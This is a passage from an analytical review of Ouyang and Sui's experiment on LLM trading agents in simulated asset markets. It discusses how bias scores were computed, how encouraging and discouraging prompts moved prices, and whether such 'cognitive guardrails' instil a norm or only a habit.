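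The largest differences were in resale and trend-following. In the files of lessons, the average score was 0.21 higher for resale and 0.18 higher for trend-following when the price was above 14. Ouyang and Sui conclude that the agents often knew the share was overpriced and bought it anyway, hoping to sell in time. The texts do predict the agents' orders.

However, the scoring instructions gave the DeepSeek model the current price, the fundamental value and recent returns along with each text, so it could identify a bubble before scoring the agent's reasons. A fairer test would hide the prices and check whether the scores still differed.

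The scores also don't separate justified decisions from mistakes. In a sample answer in the scoring instructions, the sentence "I will lock in my profits now" earns 0.5 for the disposition effect. But someone who writes that while selling a share for 20 when it is worth 14 has made a good decision. The list includes a "rational speculative bubble" alongside overconfidence and herding. The scores measure how closely a text resembles a known pattern of reasoning, which may be good or bad depending on the circumstances.

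### How far the prompts moved prices

Ouyang and Sui then wrote two prompts for each mechanism, one to encourage it and one to discourage it, and gave the same prompt to every agent in a market. For example, they discouraged trend-following by telling agents to give less weight to recent prices and to focus on the constant fundamental value and the share's cash flows. The table shows some of the results. The figures are probably average prices, because the benchmark without an extra prompt is 16.96 for all 20 mechanisms, but Ouyang and Sui don't state the unit and they discuss some of the figures as changes in the mechanisms themselves.

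| Mechanism | Encouraged | Discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that "this time is different" | 22.53 | 14.91 |
| Trend-following instead of attention to news | 22.28 | 15.44 |
| Hope of resale at a higher price | 22.02 | 15.44 |
| Forecasting from past trends | 20.15 | 14.73 |
| Herding | 17.06 | 16.46 |
| Disposition effect | 15.22 | 16.45 |
| Loss aversion | 14.09 | 16.80 |

On this reading, the average price was 2.96 too high without an extra prompt. Among the discouraging prompts, the one against forecasting from trends worked best, reducing the excess to 0.73. A prompt encouraging the belief that "this time is different" raised the excess from 2.96 to 8.53. Nine of the 20 discouraging prompts lowered the price by a statistically significant amount, and four of the 20 encouraging prompts raised it. Discouraging the disposition effect, one of the two main biases Ouyang and Sui had found,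 made no clear difference.

One result suggests that price is an unreliable measure of rationality. Of all 40 prompts, the one that brought the average price closest to 14 *encouraged* a bias, loss aversion. Agents that fear losses more than they value gains presumably bid less, which would offset the optimism of the trend followers. The market price would then look rational because two departures from rational choice cancel out. A bank that tested prompts only by their effect on prices might adopt this one and wrongly conclude that it had made its traders more rational.

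### A norm or a new habit?

Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require such prompts, which they call "cognitive guardrails", in commercial trading systems. For that purpose, the prompts may only need to work. But if a prompt has only changed a habit, it will fail when conditions change, in the same way as the cap of 70.

The experiment doesn't show whether the model understood why a trend is a poor reason to buy a share with a fixed value. The prompt might instead have made sentences about trends less likely and sentences about the number 14 more likely, with the orders following from whatever the model had just written. Either would bring the price down. The agents also responded to prompts in the opposite direction, even though their original instructions told them to be rational and the value was still 14. The average price was then 22, well above 17.74, so an agent that bought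 at that price and held the share to the end was certain to do worse than with cash. This shows that the agents hadn't accepted the standard in Hart's sense, as something to hold to when told otherwise. They may still have had some grasp of it, since people can follow silly instructions too.

A researcher could test whether an agent is applying a norm or a habit by changing the facts so that following the old pattern becomes a mistake. Suppose the prompt warns against trends and tells agents to pay no more than the share is worth. In one market, the price climbs from 14 to 24 with no news. In another, it follows the same path after the experimenters double every dividend and the redemption payment, which raises the value to 28. An agent that has learned only to distrust rising prices will refuse to buy at 24 in both markets, while one that applies the norm will buy only in the second. "Ignore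 recent trends" would be bad advice in a market like Hansen and Lee's, where a run of purchases may reveal what other traders know.

The prompts also relied on the experimenters already knowing the fundamental value. When they told the agents to concentrate on it, the instructions included the single correct number. With a real company, the same prompt would require the model to estimate that value itself. A model that in 1999 forecast enormous profits for internet companies could follow the prompt exactly and still pay very high prices for their shares.

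Ouyang and Sui acknowledge that their results may not carry over to markets where the value changes or where people and machines trade together, because their markets contained no people and used a single design with a constant value. Models also change quickly, and none of the 14 is among today's strongest. Ouyang and Sui don't claim to know whether the models' biases come from something like human thinking or from copying patterns in the training text, but they argue that agents which respond so systematically to the prompts can't merely be matching patterns by rote. That argument isn't convincing, because a prompt is text, and a model that only continues text plausibly would also respond to it.

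They add that many commercial trading systems learn from rewards or from further training on specialised data, and don't use written prompts. A written instruction to ignore trends would have no effect on such a system. Its owners would have to change its reward or training data, or fall back on constraints and thresholds applied to the orders it produces.
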